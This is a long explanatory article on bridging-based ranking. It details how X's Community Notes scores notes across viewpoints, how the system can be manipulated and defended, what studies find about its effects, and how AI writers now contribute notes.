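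On neutrality, Ovadya argues that a chronological feed rewards whoever posts most. He would like full control over his own feed, but he doubts that giving everyone this control would be enough, because journalists and politicians could still benefit from dividing people. He is right that every ranking rule has social effects, but it doesn't follow that all rules are equally intrusive. Users can predict what a chronological feed will do, and its rule isn't designed to change how they feel about anyone. Ovadya suggests that the most neutral option might be a feed that offsets division. Such a feed would be neutral in its outcome, but when supporters of chronological feeds call them neutral, they usually mean the procedure.

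### Whether the reward changes behaviour

The claim that people would post differently has been tested least. The best evidence comes from Community Notes, which used a banner to tell contributors about its change from majority rule. Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri (2026), in *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation*, compared 8,805 notes and 4,367 contributors from the months before and after the change. Contributors became more critical of one another, but less along party lines. The negative share of their interactions rose from 32% to 39%, while a measure of how cleanly they split into two opposing camps fell from 0.740 to 0.649.

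The pattern held among contributors who were active in both periods, so newcomers can't fully explain it. But there was no control group, and other changes on the platform may have contributed. Ten outside evaluators judged a sample of 160 notes and scored the later ones higher on average, but the difference was not statistically significant.

Measured polarization can also fall because people hide their disagreement. In September 2022, Community Notes began to tie permission to write notes to how well a person's ratings matched the eventual outcome. *Auditing the Auditors* (Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that the share of raters on the minority side then fell from 41.6% to 36.2%, and that those who remained on that side moved closer to the centre. The minority also participated less on controversial topics. The paper interprets this as strategic conformity. Bridging doesn't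 require a rule that penalises dissenters, but if a system uses both, a drop in measured polarization may not mean that people disagree less.

Volunteers who check facts may also respond differently from influencers who make a living from outrage. Stray and colleagues expect creators to adapt if a whole platform adopts such a ranking, but their experiment changed only what participants saw, so it gave creators no reason to post differently.

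Even if the first four claims are true, bridging is the better default only if reducing division is worth what users lose. It also matters whether users can switch bridging off. If they can, those who most enjoy divisive posts may do so, and creators of those posts will still have an audience. Ovadya sometimes goes further than a default, suggesting that regulators could require every ranking system users can choose, including middleware, to weight bridging heavily. He compares this to letting people buy any car they like as long as it is safe. A requirement would do more to change creators' incentives, but it would remove the choice that makes a default easier to accept. The existing evidence justifies trials of bridging as a default that users can leave, but it is far too weak to justify a requirement.

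### Who decides, and which divide counts

Users did not ask for a feed designed to improve their relations with political opponents. Ovadya replies that engagement ranking is no more legitimate, since most people don't "want to want" addiction or the erosion of democracy. He would leave the final decision to citizens' assemblies, in which a representative sample of the people affected hears from experts and deliberates. He accepts that an assembly might reject bridging, but he would not wait for one, because waiting favours the existing system. Until an assembly meets, the platform would still be choosing for everyone.

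Someone must also decide which divide to bridge. A platform can define the groups itself, for example as left and right, or infer them from behaviour. Community Notes infers them with matrix factorization, a statistical method that places raters and notes along a single line according to past ratings. In *Two Fault Lines*, Andreou and Sirivianos (2026) refitted the basic model to 212.9 million ratings and found two largely separate divisions rather than one. The main division was between left and right, and they interpret the other as trust in institutions.

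Among notes with at least 100 ratings that barely divided left from right, X had published 71.5% of those that were also least divisive on the second line, but only 11.7% of the most divisive. A note about vaccines could therefore unite left and right but remain unpublished because people who distrust health agencies reject it. The single-line model would rate it as less helpful without showing who disagreed. Some of these divisive notes may really have been less helpful. A second line would show the disagreement, but someone would still have to decide whether a note must bridge it, and broad approval gets harder to win as notes have to bridge more divides.

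### Minority claims and necessary conflict

In *Algorithmic Systems Designed to Reduce Polarization Could Hurt Democracy, Not Help It*, Clyde (2022) objects to an early version of Ovadya's proposal, arguing that bridging could treat pluralism as a problem. Clyde asks whether climate campaigners should have to soften alarming news to win over their opponents, and argues that society sometimes needs extreme positions to move forward.

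Supporters of bridging reply that they want to make conflict more constructive, not reduce it. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *The Algorithmic Management of Polarization and Violence on Social Media* distinguishes constructive conflict, which can be part of important social change, from destructive conflict, in which positions harden around identity. This distinction answers the objection to bridging's goal, but not the objection to using diverse approval as a measure. If most people in one group reject a demand for equal rights, the demand will score badly however constructively its supporters make it. Ovadya concedes that heavy-handed bridging might hamper necessary activism.

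Revel and colleagues measured a related problem in online discussions of campus protests, each with about 300 participants. For each of ten questions, they selected the eight comments with the highest approval across left, centre and right. On average, 15% of participants approved of none of the eight. The researchers then added a rule called justified representation. With 300 people and eight places, each place corresponds to 37.5 people, so if at least 38 people all approve of the same comment, the selection must include a comment that at least one of them approves of.

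The rule cut the unrepresented share to 4% and lowered the diverse-approval score by only about 6%. The loss could be much larger when opinions are scattered. But Revel and colleagues prove that if everyone belongs to one of two groups, and each group has a comment that all its members approve of, the best selection of eight comments without the rule can score at most a third more than the best selection with it. Ranking by Perspective API's bridging qualities left only 4% unrepresented even without the rule, perhaps because those qualities appeal to more than the three political groups.

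This repair is promising but limited. It guarantees nothing to a group of 20, and a group of 38 can count as represented even if only one member is satisfied. The researchers also had to use predictions for most votes, because each participant had rated only a few comments.

As another remedy, *Community by Design* (2025) proposes pairing a divisive post with "balancing" content from other parts of the community. Campaigners could then keep their blunt message, but it would appear beside a response they might consider misleading.

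### Imitation

If bridging brings attention, people will try to fake it. Text features are probably the easiest to imitate, since a creator can ask a chatbot to add a personal story and a curious question to an attack. Approval is harder to fake, but *Needs More Ratings* (2026) cites research showing that well-placed accounts can manipulate the Community Notes algorithm by feigning agreement across party lines. In simulations, coordinated groups of 5% to 20% of raters could also suppress helpful notes they targeted.

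Some imitation of bridging content would be harmless or even useful. If a pundit drops the insults only to reach more people, readers still see fewer insults. Fake approval would be harmful because it misrepresents what the other side thinks, so a platform would need to detect coordinated accounts, as it already does to protect engagement rankings.

### When bridging conflicts with what a user wants

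Bridging-based ranking often makes a feed more satisfying to its user as well. Someone who regrets an evening of angry political posts might welcome fewer of them. But a committed partisan might enjoy attacks on the other party and, after careful thought, still want to see them. A feed aligned with that person's considered preferences would include the attacks, while a bridging feed would rank them lower because of their expected effect on relations between the two sides. Ranking them lower would partly benefit people who never see that feed.

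Ranking by what users say they want can also reduce hostility without bridging political divides. When Milli and colleagues tried it on Twitter, the feed became less hostile mainly because it left out tweets by the reader's political opponents. In the experiment by Stray and colleagues, the alternative rankings, taken together, slightly reduced affective polarization. But participants also reported slightly worse experiences, so a platform that judged the change only by user satisfaction would have rejected it.

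A platform can limit the conflict by choosing where to apply bridging. In the version based on predicted approval by both parties, Stray and colleagues replaced only posts about political or social issues, which left recipes and music to the platform's usual ranking.

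## How Community Notes calculates agreement across viewpoints

Community Notes uses bridging to decide whether to display a fact-checking note under a post that may be misleading, which is a narrower decision than ranking a feed. Notes are often one or two sentences with a link to a source. The volunteers who write them also rate one another's notes "helpful", "somewhat helpful" or "not helpful".

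Contributors need an account more than six months old, a verified phone number and no violations of X's rules, according to *Community Notes by X*, an explainer on the forum LessWrong. At first they can only rate notes, and they can write them once their ratings have matched the outcome on at least five notes. AI accounts now write notes too, though people still do the rating. Between September 2025 and March 2026, AI accounts wrote 7.4% of notes, according to R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes*.

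### The scoring model

The central calculation treats each rating as a number: 1 for "helpful", 0.5 for "somewhat helpful" and 0 for "not helpful". It then looks for the values that make this formula fit the ratings as closely as possible:

predicted rating = global average + rater leniency + note intercept + (rater factor × note factor)

- The *global average* is a baseline that applies to every rating. Despite its name, it can be lower than the plain average of all ratings, because the other terms account for part of that average.
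- *Rater leniency* is how readily a person calls notes helpful, whatever the note.
- The *note intercept* is how helpful people find the note once the formula has accounted for their leniency and viewpoints.
- The *rater factor* and *note factor* are positions on a single line with zero in the middle. If a rater and a note are on the same side, their product is positive and the predicted rating goes up. For a note at +0.5, the product adds 0.4 for a rater at +0.8 and subtracts 0.4 for a rater at −0.8.

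Film recommenders use the same kind of formula to find films that suit a particular person, so they need the product of the two factors. Community Notes uses the product only to account for support that comes from a shared viewpoint. The intercept captures the remaining support and gives each note one score for everybody.

The system infers which side a rater is on from the ratings alone. It starts with small random factors and repeatedly adjusts all the numbers to shrink the gaps between predicted and actual ratings. Suppose two people keep approving notes that two others reject. The formula fits their ratings best if it places the two pairs on opposite sides of zero, and each note on the side of the people who liked it. Which side is positive is arbitrary. X repeats the calculation every hour, for about three million notes and 1.5 million raters.

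Bertani and colleagues caution against reading the factors as direct measures of political ideology. However, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti compared the inferred line with independent measures of ideology in 13 countries and found that it matched a left–right scale (*Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes*, 2026).

To be shown, a note needs an intercept of at least 0.40 and a factor between −0.5 and 0.5. The version in *Birdwatch* labelled notes with an intercept of −0.08 or below "not helpful" and those in between "needs more ratings". The minimum intercept for showing a note rises to 0.50 if enough raters attach the same negative tag to it. A published note keeps its status until its intercept drops below 0.39, so small changes don't make it repeatedly appear and disappear. Its status locks after two weeks.

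X also filters the raters. The 2022 version ran the model once to give each note a provisional label. It then dropped people whose early ratings matched those labels less than 66% of the time, along with authors whose own notes had done badly, and ran the model again. These filters removed about half of the raters and ratings. *Community Notes by X* objects that the rule requires people both to rate honestly and to predict what others will think, which it considers contradictory. The objection has some merit, since raters on the minority side moved towards the centre after X tied writing privileges to a similar test.

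### Two notes with a hundred ratings each

Suppose the global average is 0.2 and all raters are equally lenient. Eighty raters are at +1 and twenty are at −1. All 80 raters at +1 rate note A "helpful", and none of the 20 at −1 do. In each group, 70% rate note B "helpful" and 30% rate it "not helpful".

Leaving penalties aside for now, note A has to satisfy two equations, one for each group:

1 = 0.2 + intercept + factor

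0 = 0.2 + intercept − factor

Adding them gives 1 = 0.4 + 2 × intercept, so the intercept is 0.3 and the factor is 0.5. For note B, both groups average 0.7, so the intercept is 0.5 and the factor is zero.

| | Approval at +1 | Approval at −1 | Approval overall | Intercept | Factor | Displayed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | 100% | 0% | 80% | 0.3 | 0.5 | No |
| Note B | 70% | 70% | 70% | 0.5 | 0 | Yes |

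Note A has more supporters but fails both tests, and more support from the same side wouldn't help it pass. With 90 raters at +1 and 10 at −1, its overall approval would be 90%, above the 84% required by the pilot's original rule, but its intercept would still be 0.3.

In this example, the intercept is the average of the two groups' approval rates minus 0.2, and each group counts equally whatever its size. Strong approval from one group can therefore offset weak approval from the other, which could not happen under a rule that scored a note by its lowest approval in any group. If just four of the 20 raters at −1 approved of note A, its intercept would reach 0.40 and its factor would fall to 0.4. X now also requires a minimum number of helpful ratings from each side, typically four.

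### Why a good note has to wait

The real calculation also penalises large intercepts and factors. It adds 0.15 times the squares of the intercepts and 0.03 times the squares of the factors to the gaps between predicted and actual ratings, and minimises the total. Because the penalty on intercepts is five times as heavy, the model explains ratings by viewpoint as far as it can before it attributes them to a note's helpfulness. *Birdwatch* explains that the system's designers chose this because they thought showing a bad note would do more damage than missing a good one.

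According to *Needs More Ratings*, the penalty now has the same effect as adding about nine neutral ratings to every note. In the example, a neutral rating is 0.2, the rating the formula predicts for a note with an intercept of zero. If the factor stays at zero, then:

intercept after penalty = intercept before penalty × number of ratings ÷ (number of ratings + 9)

Note B's approval rate is the same in every row of this table.

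| Ratings of note B | Intercept after penalty | Displayed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.26 | No |
| 20 | 0.34 | No |
| 36 | 0.40 | Yes |
| 100 | 0.46 | Yes |

If the factor can vary too, the intercept with 100 ratings is slightly lower, at 0.44, because most of the raters are on one side and the model attributes a little of their support to viewpoint.

The penalty helps prevent notes from being shown because of a few lucky early ratings. A note that only half of each group would find helpful shouldn't be shown, but it has a 17% chance of getting at least seven "helpful" ratings out of its first ten. Its chance of getting at least 70 out of 100 is below one in 10,000. The penalty also stops a few friends from publishing a note by rating it before anyone else does.

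This delays notes, some of them permanently. *Needs More Ratings* examines 529,847 unpublished notes that had passed the main model's other tests. About a third had ratings that were favourable enough on average, but too few of them. After their first day, 44% of the older notes in that group received no more ratings from established raters.

The wait for ratings affects small language communities most. Andreou and Sirivianos found that notes in Greek typically had 19 ratings, compared with 37 for all notes, and that X published 7.8% of them, compared with 10.9% overall. When they adjusted for the number of ratings, the Greek rate rose to 11.7%. The shortage of raters therefore explains most of the gap, though Hindi notes remained below average after the adjustment.

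### Publishing by precedent

In November 2026, Alec Laprevotte of Harvard University proposed publishing a note when its ratings are stronger than those of notes X has already published. The method in *Needs More Ratings* keeps the model's estimates of the raters but ignores its intercept and factor for the note. For each side of the line, it records the amount of support and opposition, the number of raters, and the number of raters far from the middle. It measures support and opposition against each rater's usual generosity and caps them so that no single person has too much influence.

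A note qualifies if it meets four conditions:

1. It is at least as strong as five previously published notes on all eight measures.
2. No note that X labelled "not helpful" is at least as strong as it is on all eight.
3. Its total support is worth about eight typical ratings.
4. The first three conditions would still hold if one more person on either side opposed it as strongly as the cap allows.

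The following invented example shows the first condition for one precedent and half of the measures.

| | Support at + | Support at − | Opposition at + | Opposition at − |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published note | 4.0 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Candidate C | 4.5 | 3.2 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Candidate D | 9.0 | 2.5 | 0.6 | 1.0 |

Candidate C has more support than the precedent at every viewpoint. Candidate D has far more total support than the precedent but less on the minus side, so this precedent doesn't help it. Under this rule, unlike a weighted sum, strong support on one side can never make up for weak support on the other.

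Precedents also prevent a rating that is better than the rater's usual one from counting against a note, which can happen in the current model. In the earlier example, a "somewhat helpful" rating is worth 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. That is favourable but below the 0.40 a note has to average, so it can pull a borderline note under the threshold.

Laprevotte replayed the rule on 857,256 notes written between November 2025 and August 2026. The rule would have selected about three-quarters of the notes that X published, plus 35,945 others. It was usually faster than X on the notes both selected, but the median lead was only 0.9 hours.

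He judged quality using ratings that he had kept out of the calculation, from contributors X had picked at random. Of their helpful and unhelpful ratings, 85.8% were favourable for the added notes and 86.5% for the notes that only X had published. The figure for all of X's published notes was 90.8%. About a third of the notes added early no longer met the rule when their status locked, so X would need to keep checking them.

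Lowering the 0.40 threshold to publish a similar number of notes added worse ones. But since late 2025, X has also used a second model, the Gaussian scorer, to publish notes with fewer ratings. When Laprevotte loosened his reconstruction of that model, the notes added only by the model scored slightly higher than those added only by the precedent rule. X may therefore be able to publish more good notes without adopting precedents.

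In simulated attacks, the proposal also made it easier for coordinated accounts to promote a pending note, though much harder for them to suppress a published one. Requiring a wider margin of support made such promotion harder but eliminated most of the gain in speed. A replay also can't show how publishing a note sooner would change its later ratings.

### What a single line leaves out

X's model represents disagreement along a single dimension because its designers had little data in 2022. Adding a second dimension improved predictions only slightly at the time and made the results harder to interpret. The designers expected to add more dimensions as the number of contributors grew, but X still uses one.

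With far more ratings available, Andreou and Sirivianos tested whether adding a second line would help the model predict unseen ratings. It reduced the typical error by 6%, while adding a third line reduced it by only 0.3%. They then estimated raters' positions without using notes on COVID or Ukraine. Those positions predicted how the same people rated notes on both subjects, and the second line improved the predictions more than the first did. This is good evidence that the second line reflects a lasting viewpoint that people bring to different subjects. They interpret this viewpoint as trust in institutions, which is less certain because the second line in this test only loosely matched the one in their main analysis.

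The formula shows why a vaccine note that splits people by their trust in health agencies stays unpublished. Suppose 50 people who trust the agencies all rate the note helpful, 50 who distrust them all rate it unhelpful, and each group is half left-wing and half right-wing. The note's left–right factor is then zero, and its intercept is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3, which is too low for the note to be published.

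Adding a second line would leave the intercept at 0.3, so X would also have to change the rule to publish the note. Requiring agreement across both lines would be stricter than the current system, and accepting agreement across either would be more lenient.

Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026), four of whom work on Community Notes at X, defend the single line in *Gaming Consensus*. They say it works well because it captures the main political disagreement, and they warn that a model with more lines might start to bridge differences in taste, such as whether people like jokes in a note. Their concern is reasonable, but the COVID and Ukraine test suggests that at least the second line captures more than taste.

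The model can fail to show notes that people need, even when raters disagree along the line it measures. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that, around elections, Community Notes systematically leaves polarizing posts without notes. Even an accurate note on such a post will have a low intercept if one side rejects it.

### Biased raters

Researchers can't tell from X's data which unpublished notes were truly helpful. In *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025) instead simulated notes and raters with known qualities and ran X's public code on the resulting ratings. When every simulated rater rated every note, the code missed only 1.3% of the helpful notes. When ratings were as sparse as they are on X, it generally missed more than 40%, even though all the raters were honest.

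Bias made the results worse. When raters differed widely in leniency, more than 80% of helpful notes went unpublished. When notes were highly polarized, almost 80% of those published fell short of the helpfulness threshold. However, many errors in the simulation may be near misses. With unpolarized notes and raters, the published notes were on average only about 1% less helpful than the notes that should have been published.

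Some of these biases exist on X. *Hyperactive Minority Alter the Stability of Community Notes* (2026) reports that a small minority of contributors casts a disproportionate share of the ratings. They are selective about what they rate and much more politically polarized than contributors as a whole. Note authors also tend to favor their own side. Of the notes that Andreou and Sirivianos could match to a rater, 71% fell on the author's side of the line, compared with 50% expected by chance.

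### Coordinated raters and X's safeguards

People have also tried to influence ratings. Columbia Journalism Review's *As tech companies further embrace Community Notes* reports that a Telegram channel asked its more than 160,000 subscribers to mark a note on one of the channel's posts as unhelpful. The note had been published within about three hours, but it lost its status after about a day. The timing doesn't prove that the appeal caused the change. Reporters found at least twenty other appeals by this channel and a second one.

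In simulations by Truong and colleagues, a coordinated minority could suppress nearly all helpful notes on one side while leaving the other side's notes untouched. The filter for inaccurate raters caught dishonest raters when they were rare, but in larger numbers they shifted the consensus that the filter uses to judge accuracy and escaped detection. Fewer were needed when the honest raters were biased. The lowest share that worked was 5%, which would be a very large conspiracy on a system with over a million raters. But a typical note has only a few dozen ratings, so a much smaller group could dominate one note.

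Selvam and colleagues studied how accounts can feign agreement across viewpoints to get a poor note published. This is possible because the model infers viewpoints only from past ratings. In tests on X's historical data, small groups could lift some low-scoring notes over the publication threshold. Notes already close to the threshold were the most vulnerable, and those with the lowest scores were almost immune.

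Neither study tested the whole system. Truong and colleagues included the central model and the filter for inaccurate raters, while Selvam and colleagues analysed only the central model. They list several protections that X has built around it:

- X looks for accounts with suspiciously similar rating patterns and can discard their ratings.
- It recalculates scores without the most active 0.1% of raters, and a note that then scores too low must gather more ratings.
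- It requires helpful ratings from both sides.
- It holds a newly successful note back for a short time to collect more ratings.

X has since added another check, which Selvam and colleagues helped develop. X asks a random sample of contributors to rate a note and keeps the note hidden if their score differs too much from the overall score. An attacker can't choose who is in the sample, so faking agreement would take many more accounts.

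Most of these protections stop bad notes from appearing. They do much less to help a good note that hostile raters have voted down, because the system keeps a note hidden when there is doubt about it, which is what those raters want. Discarding coordinated ratings could help such a note, but only if X can tell a channel's followers from people who dislike the note for their own reasons.

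## What Community Notes has achieved in use

People who disagree about whether Community Notes has succeeded often judge it by different measures. The evidence is favourable on the quality of the notes X displays, mixed on whether they change what readers do, and unfavourable on how many notes appear, how soon they appear, and whether they change the people who post misleading claims.

### The quality of displayed notes

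In April 2022, Twitter surveyed users who were not contributors. Some saw a potentially misleading tweet alone, and others saw it with a note that the bridging algorithm had scored highly. *Birdwatch* reports that people who saw the note were about 26% less likely to agree with the tweet's main claim, and that this effect did not differ significantly between Democrats and Republicans. Another group rated the notes, and 64% found them helpful, including nearly 80% of Democrats and just under half of Republicans.

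An earlier survey found a larger effect, 41%, compared with 22% for notes chosen by the old majority rule. But Twitter used that survey to pick the best of several candidate algorithms, and picking the top scorer tends to overstate its effect, so the later figure is the safer estimate.

Notes did not significantly change survey respondents' answers about whether the tweet was "accurate". The researchers suspect that some people accept a correction but still feel that the tweet conveys a larger truth.

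Raters judge whether a note is helpful, not whether it is true, so their ratings alone don't show that notes are accurate. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti cite independent research that found high agreement between displayed notes and professional fact-checkers' verdicts. In their own data, 96% of notes linked to a source, most often an established news outlet, but only 3.5% cited a professional fact-check. Most notes therefore don't simply relay fact-checkers' existing work.

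### How many notes appear, and when

X never displays most Community Notes. Contributors wrote 423,915 notes between September 2025 and March 2026, and R Street Institute figures imply that X displayed about 9.6% of them. The share has been close to 10% for years.

That figure doesn't measure how many misleading posts go uncorrected, because some notes should fail, some posts attract several notes, and many false posts attract none. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, instead examined false claims about the November 2026 midterm elections and found that X's notes had failed to flag 93.1% of them, according to The Straits Times' *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says* (2026).

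Elections are a hard test for a system that requires agreement between opposing sides. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti compared Community Notes across 13 countries in *Science Advances*, using 1.9 million notes and 135 million ratings. They also looked at four elections, from a month before each vote to a week after it.

| Election | Election notes displayed | All notes displayed in the same period |
|---|---|---|
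| United States, 2024 | 6.9% | 14.7% |
| United Kingdom, 2024 | 8.2% | 10.9% |
| France, 2024 | 12.8% | 16.8% |
| Germany, 2025 | 8.6% | 11.9% |

X displayed 39% of notes about scams and impersonation, topics on which left and right have little reason to disagree. It displayed a note on 3% of the Elon Musk posts for which someone had proposed one, and on less than 0.1% of such posts by Kamala Harris's campaign. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti call this under-moderation by design.

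The gap in the table may exaggerate how many accurate notes stay hidden, since election notes could be worse. People writing about their opponents may argue more and cite fewer sources. But some good notes do stay hidden. *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election* (DiResta, 2026) describes a viral claim that one candidate, Spencer Pratt, had received none of the 24,000 votes in a batch of ballots. The claim was demonstrably false and contributors proposed fifty notes, but none of them appeared.

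The notes that do appear are usually late. In early 2025, half of them appeared more than 15 hours and 17 minutes after the post was published, and more than 4 hours and 47 minutes after the note was written. Most of the delay therefore came before anyone had written the note. In R Street Institute's newer data, the typical wait from note to verdict was about six hours. That figure includes verdicts of "not helpful", so it isn't strictly comparable, but it doesn't suggest that rating has become faster. *Community Fact-Checks Do Not Break Follower Loyalty* (Bobek and Pröllochs, 2025) cites earlier research in which half of a post's views came within 80 minutes.

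### Notes that disappear again

Notes can also disappear after X displays them. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs, 2026) followed 43,782 notes that X displayed between late 2022 and mid-2024, and found that 30.2% later disappeared. The notes that stayed up were only 7% of all the notes contributors had proposed.

Notes on health and politics were more likely to disappear, as were notes on posts by verified accounts or accounts with many followers. To find out why, the researchers compared ratings from the four hours before a note appeared with ratings from the four hours after. They sorted raters by how closely their past ratings matched the note writer's.

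Ratings arrived 39% faster once a note was displayed. Raters who usually agreed with the writer became more favourable, and those who usually disagreed became less so. Both changes were larger for notes that later disappeared. Rerunning X's algorithm without the later ratings from the writer's usual opponents raised the scores of these notes more than those of any other group.

Chuai and colleagues conclude that notes are removed more because of polarized rating than because of poor quality. Their rerun without the most critical raters can't settle this, because leaving out those raters would raise a bad note's score too. A bridging system is also supposed to withdraw a note when the other side objects. The timing of the removals is stronger evidence, because the note's text had not changed, but its appearance under a post drew in people with stronger feelings about the post's author.

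### What a note does to the spread of a post

In an A/B test by Twitter, users who saw notes on posts were 25% to 34% less likely to like or retweet those posts than users who did not see the notes. This is strong evidence about individual choices, but an A/B test can't capture the whole effect on a post, since one person's choices also change what others see.

In *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online*, Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025) estimated the whole effect of a note on a post's engagement and spread. They tracked 40,078 posts for which contributors had proposed notes between March and June 2023. A note appeared on 6,757 of them. For each of these, the researchers built a synthetic control, a weighted blend of posts whose notes had stayed hidden. They chose the weights so that the blend's views, likes, replies and reposts followed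 the same path as the real post's until its note appeared. They then used the blend's later path to estimate what would have happened to the post without a note.

Suppose a post has 1,000 reposts when its note appears, and a blend of two posts that show no note (60% of one and 40% of the other) has followed the same path until then. Over the next two days, the blend gains 500 more reposts and the real post gains 270. The note has then cut later reposts by 46%, but the post's total by only 15%, from 1,500 to 1,270. The actual average reductions differ in the same way.

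| | Reduction after the note appeared | Reduction over the post's whole life |
|---|---|---|
| Reposts | 46.1% | 11.6% |
| Likes | 44.1% | 13.3% |
| Replies | 21.9% | 6.9% |
| Views | 13.5% | 5.5% |

The repost figures imply that about three-quarters of a typical post's reposts had already happened when its note arrived, so how quickly a note appears makes a large difference.

| Time from post to note | Reduction in later reposts | Reduction in total reposts |
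|---|---|---|
| 1 to 12 hours | 49.6% | 24.9% |
| 12 to 23 hours | 44.1% | 12.3% |
| 23 to 47 hours | 38.8% | 4.3% |
| More than 47 hours | 6.2% | 0.1% |

In the group of posts whose notes took longest to appear, views after the note grew 13.6% more than expected and replies grew 27.0% more. A very late note may draw attention back to a post that people had forgotten.

The comparison may be unfair, because posts whose notes fail may be more divisive than posts whose notes succeed. Slaughter and colleagues checked this by using only comparison posts whose notes had scored highly, which made little difference. They also ran the analysis as if each note had appeared an hour early and found no effect during that hour, as expected if the method is sound. Other researchers, using a different method, had estimated that notes reduced later reposts by 46% to 55% over the same four months.

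Slaughter and colleagues found that notes reduced later reposts by 55.1% on right-leaning posts and by 41.8% on left-leaning ones. They had reason to expect the opposite, since Republicans are less likely to rate notes as helpful. Other studies found that notes in the United States appeared on 12.9% of the right-leaning posts for which someone had proposed one, compared with 8.3% of the left-leaning posts, and that notes on posts by left-leaning authors were more likely to disappear. None of these comparisons isolates the effect of politics, because the posts may also differ in subject, popularity or speed of correction. Left-leaning authors may also delete more of their corrected posts, which would remove those posts from the count.

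Notes also shortened the chains of reposts from person to person, by more than the fall in reposts alone would explain. This fits the idea that notes influence an author's followers less than they influence strangers who see the post through someone else.

A note can do all this for its own post and still barely affect the total amount of misinformation people share. Suppose a platform has 100 misleading posts of equal popularity, notes appear on ten of them, and each of those ten loses 11.6% of its reposts. Total reposts of misleading posts then fall by about 1.2%. Popular posts may attract more notes, which would make the fall somewhat larger, but ordinary swings in the news could still hide it. Studies of engagement across a whole platform can therefore find no overall drop even though notes work where they appear.

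### Whether authors change

In *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users*, Chuai, Renault and colleagues (2026) tested whether a public correction makes users more careful, using data from 19,854 accounts and almost 12 million posts. They counted each user's original posts in the four weeks before and after a note appeared. They then compared the change with that for users whose similar posts had notes that stayed hidden, so that anything affecting both groups would cancel out.

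After a first correction, the number of posts fell by 0.1%, with a margin of error of about 2.7 points either way. A GPT model also classified posts from the four days before the correction and the four days after. The number it classified as misleading rose by 3.8%, which was not statistically significant, and the margin of error rules out a fall of more than 0.7%. If notes make authors more careful, the effect is very small or takes longer than four days to appear.

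The worst offenders may react differently from the average. The quarter of accounts whose earlier posts were most misleading posted 10.2% more after a correction. Their misleading posts rose by 8.3%, but this increase was no longer significant once the researchers adjusted for the number of comparisons. The misleading share of their posts did not change. Chuai and colleagues suggest that these users may feel threatened and respond by posting more, although the researchers did not observe whether the users had noticed the note. The study also left out accounts that had since been suspended or deleted, which may include some of the worst offenders.

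Authors would have more reason to change if they lost followers after being corrected. Bobek and Pröllochs tracked daily follower counts for 2,142 accounts before and after 3,516 posts in 2024. They estimated that a note changed daily follower growth by an average of 0.01 percentage points, with a plausible range of −0.14 to +0.16 points.

Bobek and Pröllochs conclude that followers stay loyal, perhaps because they follow people for social or political reasons rather than for accuracy. The result rules out a mass departure of followers from corrected accounts, but not a modest slowdown in their growth. These accounts were gaining about 0.42% a day after their notes appeared, and a loss of 0.14 points would be a third of that. Many followers had also probably seen the post before it carried a note.

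Earlier research found that authors are more likely to delete a post once it has a note, so a note can get a claim removed without making its author less likely to post another.

### How the rules changed the raters

X's rules also affect how its volunteers behave. In September 2022, X began requiring contributors to build a record of ratings that matched notes' eventual outcomes before they could write notes themselves. Raters on the minority side moved towards the centre after that change. Writers lose the right to write notes if X labels three of their last five "not helpful".

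Alimohammadi and colleagues, who found that shift, also followed 1,202 people who were active before and after the change. The correlation between their ratings and how well a note matched their viewpoint fell from 0.79 to 0.53. People may have been judging notes more fairly, as bridging is supposed to encourage, or they may have been guessing what the majority would say. The relative shortage of notes on controversial topics after the change supports the second explanation, because disagreeing has the worst consequences on those topics.

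The timing makes it hard to blame the reward rule alone. The researchers divided their data at 1 October 2022, and five days later Twitter began showing notes to everyone in the United States. Viewpoints had also been converging before the rule existed. In a November 2026 study, Bertani and colleagues found that the split between two camps of contributors began to weaken in March 2022, right after bridging replaced majority rule, and kept weakening gradually until their data end that September.

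Bertani and colleagues suggest that contributors rated one another more harshly over those months because they were building the record they needed to write notes. Pointing to a flaw takes less work than checking that a note's sources support it. But the requirement to have such a record took effect only in the last month of their data, so it can't explain most of the increase.

Alimohammadi and colleagues propose rewarding raters for consistency instead of agreement. Their method estimates how a person usually rates, given their leniency and viewpoint, and gives more weight to people whose ratings stay close to that pattern, so someone who reliably dissents would keep their influence. On X's data, it predicted unseen ratings better than the current method.

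### Notes written by AI

X began letting outside developers connect AI note writers in 2025. In R Street Institute's data, the AI writers' share of new notes rose from 0.2% in September 2025 to 12.7% in March 2026, while people kept writing about as many notes as before.

| September 2025 to March 2026 | AI notes | Human notes |
|---|---|---|
| Displayed | 18.0% | 8.9% |
| Found helpful, among notes with a verdict | 88.8% | 68.5% |
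| Typical time from note to verdict | 6.0 hours | 6.3 hours |
| Ratings used for each displayed note | 304 | 908 |

The last row may be the most important because raters' attention is scarce. With the same number of ratings, AI writers produced about three times as many displayed notes. Raters praised the AI notes' directness, sourcing and neutral tone, and most often complained that a note was unnecessary.

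The comparison doesn't establish that AI writes better notes about the same posts. AI accounts choose what to write about, and they may pick scams or fake images that people easily agree on. If so, they will add many notes without helping much with election posts. They also can't speed up the ratings, though they could shorten the wait for someone to write a note, which is longer than the wait for ratings.

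Only 24 AI accounts were active in that period. X's AI tools have since spread, and *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026) presents them as an open way to increase coverage. It also cites a report by Indicator, a publication about online deception, that eight AI bots now write half of X's notes. If so, a few developers now have a lot of influence over which posts get checked.

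### Meta, TikTok and YouTube

Other platforms have adopted the method to different degrees. YouTube announced a pilot in June 2024, and Meta launched its own version in April 2025. TikTok followed a few months later with Footnotes, which supplements professional fact-checking instead of replacing it, according to ISD's *The trust consensus paradox*. YouTube and TikTok are still testing their systems.

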